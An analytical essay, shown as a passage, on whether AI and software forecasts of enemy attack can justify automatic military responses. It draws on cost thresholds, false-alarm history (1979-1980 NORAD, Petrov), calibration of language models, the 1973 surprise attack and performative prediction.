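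A commander deciding whether to let software act needs a Type 1 result. Suppose an automatic response is safe only when the location error is 50 m or less, and the commander wants that accuracy 90% of the time. RAID's 33.9% is far better than the staff's 9.6% but still well below 90%. The commander has to count errors caused by bad sensors and enemy deception, because the response will take place under those conditions. A Type 1 result applies only to conditions like those of the test, so the commander would also want results against many kinds of opponent.

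A predict-act system would also need reliable confidence scores. RAID attached a likelihood to its predictions, but neither Ownby and Kott nor Kott and Milks report whether those likelihoods were calibrated, so that events rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Software can have a lower average distance error than a human staff and still give misleading probabilities.

The Army used RAID much more cautiously. Kott and Milks report that the Army was adopting it as a semi-automated tool for estimating enemy actions, and tried it in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. A company commander used it from a command vehicle and a battalion staff used it at a workstation. It marked likely ambushes, concealed positions and routes of retreat. Kott and Milks give no accuracy results for these exercises.

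### The claim of warning "days in advance"

A more recent claim comes from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a series begun by US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. The third experiment, GIDE 3, took place in July 2021 and involved all 11 US combatant commands. Later that month General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, told reporters that the AI tools gave commanders "the ability to see days in advance". Defense One reported the claim under the headline *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*.

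VanHerck's example of what the software did was anomaly detection, a more modest task. According to the transcript in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), the software learned the average number of cars in a car park at a site connected with a competitor and sent an alert if the number changed enough. People could then direct another sensor, such as a satellite, to take a closer look.

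Much of the gain seems to have come from reading existing data sooner. VanHerck said that the information was not new and that the military had previously analysed it only later, if at all. About 98% of the data from one chain of warning radars had gone unanalysed. "Days in advance" may therefore mean days before an analyst would otherwise have noticed a change, rather than days before the adversary made a decision.

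In an interview with Breaking Defense about Russia's build-up near Ukraine in March 2021, VanHerck also asked what diplomats and allies could have done with "three additional days of notification". The figure was explicitly hypothetical, and nobody had measured a three-day gain.

There appear to be no published figures for how often the alerts were right. Neither the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) nor NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* gives any, though they may exist, since much of the experiment is classified. Without them, the lead time is hard to interpret, because software that sent an alert about every busy car park would also give days of warning about the one that mattered. VanHerck was also not a neutral judge, because he ran the experiment and wanted the department to field the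 tools quickly. He did stress that humans would still make all the decisions.

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counts twelve GIDE events, which defence officials described as generally successful. US Central Command said that tools from one later event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Another later event joined two data systems so that planners could immediately see the logistics problems in a course of action. These gains in volume and speed give little evidence of whether forecasts of an opponent are correct. GAO also found that the organisers had not shared their lessons widely, and that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress towards its wider command-and-control goals.

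### Recent forecasts of air combat and armed conflict

Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained four kinds of model to predict which side would win a simulated two-against-two engagement between aircraft flown by software. The models used 53 features, including distance, altitude, speed and remaining missiles. One model predicted the winner 87.8% of the time after one minute, and the best overall reached 91.7%.

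These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, which Li and Castor do not give in their abstract. If the same side wins 85% of the engagements, someone who always names that side will be right 85% of the time. Predicting the winner is also easier in one respect than forecasting an opponent's choices. A side with more missiles and a better position may win whatever the other side does, so a model can predict the result without knowing what either side will do next.

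For conflicts between and within states, SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (April 2025) concluded that no AI system could then reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. It added that the technology was changing rapidly, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Academic forecasters publish more detailed evidence, much of it from comparisons with VIEWS, a system that forecasts political violence.

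*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict involving states, up to a year ahead. It divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of cells had any recorded deaths, so a forecast of no deaths everywhere would be right more than 99.6% of the time while missing every death that occurred.

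Because simple accuracy is useless here, they scored whole probability distributions with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the number who actually died, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If ten people die, a forecast of certainly zero deaths scores 10, while a forecast that gives equal chances to zero and ten scores 2.5 because it allowed for the possibility of violence.

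The table gives average scores for their main model and two simple baselines. One baseline predicts no deaths anywhere, and the other predicts that each cell's monthly count will stay close to the last available one.

| Year | Main model | No deaths anywhere | Last count continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.386 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.144 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.165 |
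| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.457 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 9.750 |

How much better the model looks depends greatly on the baseline. In 2023 its score was about 45 times better than the "last count" baseline but only 4% better than forecasting no deaths. Over the six years, its advantage over "no deaths" ranged from about 1% to 12%.

Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these margins understate the model's value, because the many peaceful cells dominate the average. Their experiment with simulated data suggests that small differences in score can reflect sizeable improvements in places with violence. On another measure, which rewards assigning a high probability to the right range of deaths, the model scored 29% better than a forecast of "no deaths" in 2023. It also ranked first at this geographic scale in a VIEWS competition to forecast months that had not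 yet happened. The model seems to be one of the best available, but it is still far from able to predict with confidence that people will die in a particular place next month.

When events are rare, a system can also look better on one measure than on another. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces two scores for an earlier VIEWS ensemble. Its AUC was 0.948, which means that a randomly chosen violent case would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful one about 95% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.277, which means roughly that if users flagged the riskiest cases first and gradually lengthened the list, about 28% of the flagged cases would be violent on average. Peaceful cases are so numerous that even a small proportion with high risk scores can outnumber the violent ones.

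Much of the forecasting skill comes from the tendency of violence to recur in the same places. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* used only four measures of exposure to past conflict and came within 0.007 of the VIEWS ensemble's average precision. HydraNet, the model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), used only patterns of past violence and had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested. These results are encouraging for aid agencies that want to know where an existing conflict may continue or spread. They are less helpful to a commander who wants warning of a first attack by a state that has been at peace, because no recent local violence precedes such an attack.

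The difficulty also depends on how large an area and how long a period the forecast covers. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, or 40% of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. The base rate for a conflict death in a country within a year is about a hundred times higher than for one cell in one month. A forecast for a country over a year could easily be more accurate, but it would be far too vague to trigger a military response.

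An automatic response depends heavily on timing, which is where these forecasts are weakest. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses six-month forecasts and suggests that dynamic predictions 12 months ahead are probably unreliable. Mittermaier and colleagues' model beat its baselines up to a year ahead, but it predicted where people would die better than when, and its forecasts for a given grid cell rarely rose and fell with the actual violence. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but significant violence followed.

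## When a forecast justifies an automatic response

A forecast can be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, because going outside takes only a few minutes and staying in a fire could kill them. The right response to a forecast of attack also depends on how likely the attack is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

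### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, F the cost of a false response (one made when there is no attack), and M the cost of a missed attack. A system that responds pays F if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A system that holds back pays M if the attack comes, so its expected cost is pM. Responding is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

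A predict-act system's confidence threshold should equal the right-hand side. This rule is standard in machine learning, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version for any choice between two predictions. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

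Suppose a wasted interceptor does 1 unit of harm and a hit on a ship does 100. Firing at an incoming object is then justified when the probability that it will hit the ship exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If the response is instead a strike on the enemy's airfield before any aircraft takes off, a missed attack still does 100 units of harm, but a mistaken strike starts a war and does 1,000. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

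The probabilities differ as well as the thresholds. Once a missile is in flight, a track forecast can show that it will almost certainly hit, far above the 1% that interception needs. Before the launch, the ship has only a behaviour forecast, usually of a rare event, and the strike needs 91%. So it can be reasonable to automate interception and unreasonable to automate a pre-emptive strike, even for someone who trusts the software equally in both jobs. (The figure of 1 for a false interception assumes that no airliner is nearby, which has not always been true of interceptors in service.)

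M should include only the loss that the response would prevent. A ship that doesn't strike the airfield can still shoot down missiles later. If interception would prevent 80% of the damage, the strike can prevent only the remaining 20%, and the threshold for striking rises to 98%. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure gains and losses from inconsistent baselines. A planner who counts destroyed enemy aircraft as a gain from striking and again as a loss from waiting will get a threshold that is too low.

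Even a very small probability of attack can justify a response if the loss from responding is small enough compared with the loss from an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models a US Navy analyst in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Every half-day the analyst receives one piece of evidence, the radio silence of the Japanese carriers, and either issues an alert or waits. Even on 6 December, the day before the attack, the model puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. It still recommends an alert on 2 December, because it sets the loss from an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack.

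The model improves on the simple rule by including the option to wait. The rule compares responding now with never responding, whereas an analyst with two days left before the fleet must move can use them to collect more evidence. But the model assumes that war was coming eventually, so an alert could be premature but never false. That assumption is defensible for December 1941 but would be badly wrong in most crises, which end without an attack.

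### Why most alarms can be false

The p in the rule is the probability of an attack given that the alarm has sounded, which can be low even when the sensor is accurate. Suppose one in 10,000 cases is a real attack, and the sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other cases. In a million cases, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so p would be about 9%.

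An alarm that is right 9% of the time is reliable enough to trigger the interceptor automatically, but far too unreliable to trigger the strike. For its alarms to be right 91% of the time, the sensor would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 cases to about one in 100,000. Axelsson (1999) found that software for detecting intruders on computer networks would need a similarly low false alarm rate, and called it "perhaps unattainably low".

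A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and only one of the 1,000 false ones, so an alarm from both is right about 99% of the time. However, a system that waits for both sensors misses about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

Much of this gain disappears if the sensors' errors are not independent. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same sunlit cloud confuses both, there are 98 real alarms and 100 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 50%. If it repeats all of them, the probability stays at 9%. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore treat dependent sources as a single source in their model.

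On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and false warnings appeared on screens there, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Because all the screens displayed data from one computer system, their agreement was no extra evidence of an attack.

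The US system had a better check built in. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor while radars track the missile itself, so something that fools one is less likely to fool the other. The check helped on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began replacing zeros with 2s in messages about the number of missiles launched. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then more. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the command posts were receiving different numbers, so officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

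Those officers could look at some sensor data that had not passed through the faulty chip. Fusion software that combines all sensor data into one score could remove this protection, because an error in the fusion step would affect the whole score. Whether sensors provide independent evidence therefore depends on the entire path from sensor to decision.

The number of tracks a system examines also matters. A system that examines 1,000 tracks a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces about 36 false alarms a year. If one real attack comes in that year, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real.

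Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, US officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor data or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. The officers also held four higher-level conferences, prompted by a falling rocket body, the simulated attack, an odd-looking Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. None of these events was an attack. A system that responded automatically to every possible threat would have done so about twice a week.

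Operators can wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, where acting on every signal is wasteful because so few users are hackers. Waiting works when damage builds up slowly or the attack is still days away. It is much less useful against a missile that will arrive in 50 seconds, although even then a few more radar measurements may be worth the delay.

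### When a confidence score is a probability

The threshold rule works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Many systems produce confidence scores between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated this way.

One cause is training data. Real attacks are rare, so engineers may train software on a set in which half the examples are attacks. A score of 99% may be correct for that set and wildly wrong elsewhere. Elkan shows how to correct it. If b is the proportion of attacks in the training set and b′ the proportion in real use, then

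new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

If attacks make up half of the training cases (b) but only one in 10,000 cases in use (b′), a score of 99% corresponds to a probability of attack of about 1%. The odds change from 99 to 1 in favour of an attack to about 100 to 1 against. The correction assumes that attacks and harmless activity each look the same in use as they did in training, so it fails against an enemy who prepares in a new way.

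A high score can also come from software that has misread its sensors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches that had not happened. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said the system had given the warning its "highest" confidence. The Arms Control Association notes that the system was newly installed and that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) finds that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, when its operators have the least experience judging how far to trust its scores.

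Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they were on average 88% confident and 79% correct. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, they put that chance at 34.2%, but only 9.6% of the guesses were close enough. Models built for step-by-step reasoning judged their own accuracy much better. Across all versions of this test, their confidence averaged 53.5% and they scored 54.2%, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

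So calibration can improve, and newer models may well be better still. But an enemy's decisions have no equivalent of life tables, which give an exact answer for the chance of dying at a certain age. Calibration also depends on model size. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (three to nine billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. A vehicle or ship that has lost its data link might have to rely on a model of about that size.

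Engineers can often correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with outcomes. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tested language models on classifying reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, calls this step mandatory and warns that automated systems without it could produce many false positives. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a simple adjustment cut one image classifier's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar images. But on badly corrupted images, adjustment made another classifier's calibration worse. This is worrying for military use, because software adjusted on peacetime data would be needed most when conditions had changed.

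Adjusting the forecasts also requires data on outcomes. Checking whether forecasts of 91% come true 91% of the time takes dozens of such forecasts, and no military has a record of dozens of surprise attacks by the same opponent under similar conditions. Exercises can provide enough cases but, as with the Army's training-centre data, they only record how the people playing the enemy behave.

Good calibration is not enough either. A system that always gives the base rate, 0.01% in the earlier example, is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning. Like the forecast of no deaths anywhere, it can also score well when events are rare. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this point about the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases and missed all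 five that occurred. A simple statistical model using eleven numbers about recent events predicted all five, and its scores imply about 17 false alarms. Under the threshold rule, 17 false responses are better than five missed attacks if a missed attack does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a false response.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

White wants commanders to set the required confidence themselves. They would raise it to near-certainty in a "murky gray-zone crisis", meaning hostile activity short of open war, and lower it in fast defensive fighting, where survival depends on speed.

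The threshold rule supports White's advice only if, in an ambiguous crisis, the harm from a false response (F) grows more than the harm from a missed attack (M). During open war, a mistaken shot at an enemy aircraft is unlikely to start anything new, so F is low. In a gray-zone crisis, the same shot might start the war. But M may rise too, because the first blow of a war can be the most damaging. If F and M both become ten times larger, the threshold doesn't change. The assumption that F grows more than M seems right for strikes but is less clear for close-in defence, since a ship that waits for near-certainty about an incoming missile may not survive.

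A system may also be unable to reach "near-certainty". The single sensor in the earlier example could never justify a probability above 9%, whatever number its display showed. If the system reported accurate probabilities, the automatic response would never trigger at a 91% threshold. That might be the right outcome, but a commander should know that the threshold has disabled the response.

A movable threshold also requires more of the software. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on evaluating medical classifiers, points out that a system with one fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities only at that threshold, because elsewhere it only has to determine which side a case falls on. A commander who switches between thresholds of 1% and 91% needs probabilities that are accurate at both.

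Someone has to choose values for F, the harm from a false alert, and M, the harm from a missed one. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the papers of senior US officials from 1941 and found no statement of how those officials weighed the two, so they chose the numbers themselves, "justified only by the authors' sense of history". Their model also assumes one decision-maker with one set of preferences, while in 1941 the Army and Navy had separate chiefs. Today a ship's captain might reasonably think first of the crew and set F at 1, while the government might set it at 1,000 because a mistake could start a war. With M at 100, these different values of F put the captain's threshold at 1% and the government's at 91%.

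In practice, officers well below the government can make this choice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reports that Israeli officers set the threshold above which the Lavender system could mark a person as a target. Lavender selects people to attack rather than forecasting an attack, but setting its threshold also involves judging which mistakes are acceptable. White is right that commanders must understand these settings. But the political leadership should set F for a response that could start a war, because the whole country would bear the consequences.

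It is even harder to decide whether a person or software should judge when a gray-zone crisis has become open war. That change happens when one side attacks, which is the event the system is meant to forecast. If a person adjusts the threshold, the first attack will probably arrive before they have lowered it. If software adjusts it, a single fault can both produce a false warning and lower the threshold for acting on it. The simulated data of November 1979 showed 2,200 missiles. Software using the same data to judge the tempo of the fighting would have registered a massive attack and lowered the threshold in response to a false warning. At a minimum, the assessment of the situation should use different evidence from the forecast, and a person should have to approve any lowering of the threshold.

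### Responses that the commander can undo

An automatic response is much easier to justify if it does little harm and can be reversed. A false alert followed by a stand-down wastes some fuel, sleep and training time, so a low forecast probability is enough to justify an alert. An alert also keeps other options open while more evidence arrives. A commander could let software wake the crew at a probability of 1% and move the ship at 10%, but leave any strike to a person.

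US practice in 1980 resembled this. When the false data appeared on 3 June, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, then told them to shut the engines down and stay aboard. Hart and Goldwater call this prudent because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape, and because sending them to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders. They conclude that people had prevented any "irrevocable reaction".

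A side that starts its bombers' engines knows it can stop them, but its opponent may see only bombers preparing to take off. In the November 1979 incident, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter five days later that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top US leaders had not known of the warning at the time. After the 1980 incidents, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might start a "chain reaction", and a US defence official could not assure them that this would not happen.

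The letter is limited evidence because it was sent after newspapers had reported the incident, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert as it happened. It shows that Soviet leaders found such alerts alarming, but not how they would have reacted while one was under way.

F should include the opponent's possible reaction, because even a small chance of a very bad one can outweigh a response's other effects. Suppose an alert does 1 unit of harm in itself, with a 1% chance that the opponent mistakes it for preparation to attack and does something that causes 10,000 units. The expected harm from a false alert is then 1 + 100 = 101. If M is 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 50%, even though the commander can still cancel the alert at any moment.

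The US military made reversible responses harder to trigger after June 1980. Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under a new rule listed in a declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive, the command would wait for a set level of confidence from NORAD or for data directly from the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued procedures in June 1980 for confirming warnings before forces moved, according to a history in the same archive.

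It is doubtful whether a forecast justifies automatic jamming. Engineers may class jamming as reversible because it does no physical damage and stops when the operator switches it off. But an opponent whose radar is suddenly jammed can no longer see that no attack is coming, and may assume that one is. Moving forces can also be a doubtful case, because the purpose of a movement may be unclear. An opponent can easily recognize a ship turning away as defensive, but dispersing aircraft is harder to interpret.

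The safest steps to automate are those the opponent can't see, such as waking a duty officer, pointing another sensor at suspicious activity, comparing the alarm with raw sensor data, or preparing interceptors without switching on their radars. White's proposal to make "silent standby" an automatic default is an example. These steps have a low F even after allowing for the opponent's reaction, so a forecast that is right only a few per cent of the time could justify them.

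## Deception, rare events and responses that change the forecast

The threshold rule takes the probability of attack as given. But a system that gave accurate probabilities in every test can still fail in a crisis, for four reasons. The opponent may plant false signs. The situation may be unlike anything in the system's data. The opponent may learn how the system responds and plan around it. And the response may itself make an attack more or less likely.

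Israel faced most of these problems in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Its forecasters were people, but software would have had the same evidence.

### How Egypt surprised Israel

About 80% of Israel's army were reservists, so its defence depended on warning. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence was supposed to give at least two days' notice of an attack and had said in writing that five or six was more likely. Its analysts relied on what Israelis call "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles to offset Israel's air force. This belief was based on good information from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. Most experts who have examined the evidence think Marwan really was spying for Israel.

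Copple (2024) explains in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force, so Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such raids, and now planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first. Software trained on Egyptian doctrine would probably have monitored the airfields too.

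Egypt also planted false signs. From the late 1960s it held yearly exercises near the canal, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the war it called up reservists, apparently for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them. It attacked two days later. An anomaly detector would have been vulnerable to the same deception.

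Even a correct observation can mislead. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, the radio silence of Japan's carriers is evidence of a coming attack. Copple reports that the US Navy's intelligence officer in Hawaii took the same silence to mean the carriers were still in home waters, while Japanese shore stations sent false traffic to confuse anyone listening.

An attack that looks reckless is especially easy to hide. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies to the Hamas attack of October 2023 the strategist Michael Handel's idea that the riskier an attack appears, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky. Israeli officials had seen signs of the plan but judged that Hamas could not fight its way through an alert Israeli army. Game search could produce the same error if its scores are calculated for an alert defender, because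 it would rate the attack as hopeless and forecast that it won't happen.

### Two routes and one reserve

Suppose an attacker can come by a coast road or a mountain pass, and the defender has one reserve force. The attack fails if the reserve is on the right route; otherwise the defender loses 10 units. Forecasting software monitors trucks and radio traffic, and in tests it predicts the right route 80% of the time. A defender who always sends the reserve to the forecast route can therefore expect to lose an average of 2 units per attack.

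Now the attacker works out what the software measures, sends empty trucks and false radio traffic up the coast road, and attacks through the pass. If the feint always works, the attacker effectively chooses where the defender's reserve goes, and the defender loses 10 units every time. Placing the reserve by coin toss would lose only 5 on average.

The defender could follow the forecast only some of the time, or keep the reserve between the routes. Suppose a reserve kept there reaches either route late, so the defender loses 4 units.

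| Defender's rule | Average loss, attacker never feints | Average loss, feint always works |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the forecast | 2 | 10 |
| Follow it three times in four, otherwise do the opposite | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 5 |
| Hold the reserve in the middle | 4 | 4 |

Randomising limits the damage from deception but loses some of the value of a good forecast. It also works only if the attacker must commit before seeing where the reserve went. The central reserve does better here, but if the routes were further apart and arriving late meant a loss of 6 units, the coin toss would do better on average. With the numbers in the table, the defender should follow the forecast only if successful feints make up less than a quarter of attacks, a proportion that the 80% accuracy in tests does not measure.

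War on the Rocks notes that commanders have often hesitated to use deception because it diverts resources from the real attack and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Deception can still bring large gains, as when the Allies convinced Germany to expect the 1944 invasion of France at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. A defender who keeps a central reserve gives the attacker less reason to try a feint.

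Israel hedged against its forecast in 1973, but not enough. After a warning from King Hussein of Jordan, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, sent an extra armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, doubling the number of tanks there. Brookings credits this with saving the Golan front. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, adds that the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October even though military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely. It describes this step as far from sufficient, partly because Elazar and Dayan overestimated what the regular army could do without the reserves.

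### An opponent who learns

An attacker may need only a few probes to learn what sets off a system with a fixed threshold, because the system responds consistently, while human commanders may respond differently to the same signs on different days. White warns that an enemy could then feed in "synthetic anomalies" to trigger pre-emptive actions that serve the enemy's plan. People already adapt to civilian software in this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to get a better score from a credit model, until the model no longer works.

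Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated a contest in which both sides learn. A mover crossed a grid towards one of five possible goals, and a neural network, the observer, guessed the goal from roughly the first half of the path. After each of 400 rounds, the observer learned the true goal and the mover learned the observer's guess. A mover with a largely fixed deceptive route did well at first, but the observer soon learned to identify its goal. A mover that varied its routes and anticipated the observer's learning remained deceptive throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

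As the observer learned over the rounds, pursuers guided by its guesses caught every kind of mover more often, although they caught the adaptive mover least. The simulation also favors the mover by showing it the forecast, which real opponents rarely see. But an automatic response that visibly moves forces would reveal the forecast to them.

More data won't necessarily expose a deception if the deceiver produced all of it. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an observer tried to infer which agent was real from 500 simulated records of behaviour. Once the deception was strong enough, the observer always chose a decoy the deceiver had selected in advance.

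### Contradictory reports and unfamiliar wars

Language models cope better with missing reports than with false ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.84 with full information and 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the sentences. When they replaced 40% of the tactical data with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, it scored 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and follow it, when they should have become more cautious.

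The best model's score also varied with the type of war, from 0.93 on wars between states to 0.75 on hybrid and gray-zone conflicts. Li and colleagues suggest that conventional wars are better represented in the models' training text. If so, the models are weakest in the kind of crisis where White wants near-certainty before a system acts.

The study measures decisions rather than forecasts, and three of the tested models also served as judges. It dates from early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. It compares the models only with each other, not with officers, who can also be fooled. In DARPA's experiments, RAID and the human staff both missed more than half of the enemy's feints.

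### When the response changes the outcome

A forecast is self-defeating if it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of self-defeating forecasts. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and congest it.

Israel's forecast of peace in 1973 was self-defeating in this sense. It kept the reservists at home, which made an attack more attractive, and Egypt's deception aimed to produce exactly that result. Israeli leaders also worried about the opposite effect. According to *Interlude Complacent Alert*, they feared that total mobilisation would cause escalation, in which case a forecast of war would have helped to start one. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how such fears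 might compound, as each side becomes more likely to attack because of what it thinks the other fears. (Two automated systems could do this to each other much faster.)

A public forecast can still come true after people react to it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a condition that makes this possible. Let R(f) be the probability of an event once people have reacted to a forecast of f. If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, then R(f) = f for at least one forecast f.

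When a system responds only above a confidence threshold, the probability of attack can change abruptly at that threshold, leaving no forecast that would be correct. Suppose the opponent will attack with a probability of 60% if the defender does nothing and 5% if the defender goes on alert, and the system orders an alert whenever its forecast exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% triggers an alert, which cuts the true probability to 5%. Any forecast of 50% or less triggers no alert, so the true probability is 60%.

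More than one value can be correct for a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the system orders a mobilisation whenever it forecasts a probability of attack above 50%. The mobilisation frightens the opponent, raising the probability that it attacks from 10% to 70%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would then both be accurate. Over 100 such crises, a system that always forecast 70% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have caused about 60 of the 70 attacks. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts which shape outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

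The effect can also be gradual. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an outcome that drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability.

If the original probability was 10%, the system forecasts 60% and α is 0.8, the new probability is 50%. The forecast then appears to be off by 10 percentage points, though it was originally off by 50.

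*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines one remedy, which is to make a separate forecast for each possible action. In the alert example, the system would report a 60% chance of attack without an alert and a 5% chance with one. Both forecasts remain correct whatever the system does, provided that the opponent reacts only to the action and not to the forecast. They are also more useful to a commander, who can see that an alert lowers the risk by 55 percentage points. In the mobilisation example, the commander would see that mobilising raises the risk by 60 points.

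### Warnings that nobody can score

The defender can test only one of those conditional forecasts, because it either alerts the force or doesn't. If it does and no attack follows, the alert may have prevented an attack, or no attack may have been coming.

According to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, Elazar expected an Egyptian attack in May 1973 and ordered a partial mobilisation. When no attack came, Israeli intelligence claimed that its sceptical estimate had been right, and this contributed to its mistake in October. But the lack of an attack was weak evidence for the sceptics, since the mobilisation might have deterred Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes the reason for the mobilisation, arguing from official records that Israel called up the reserves for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the episode did not test whether mobilisation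 deters an attack.

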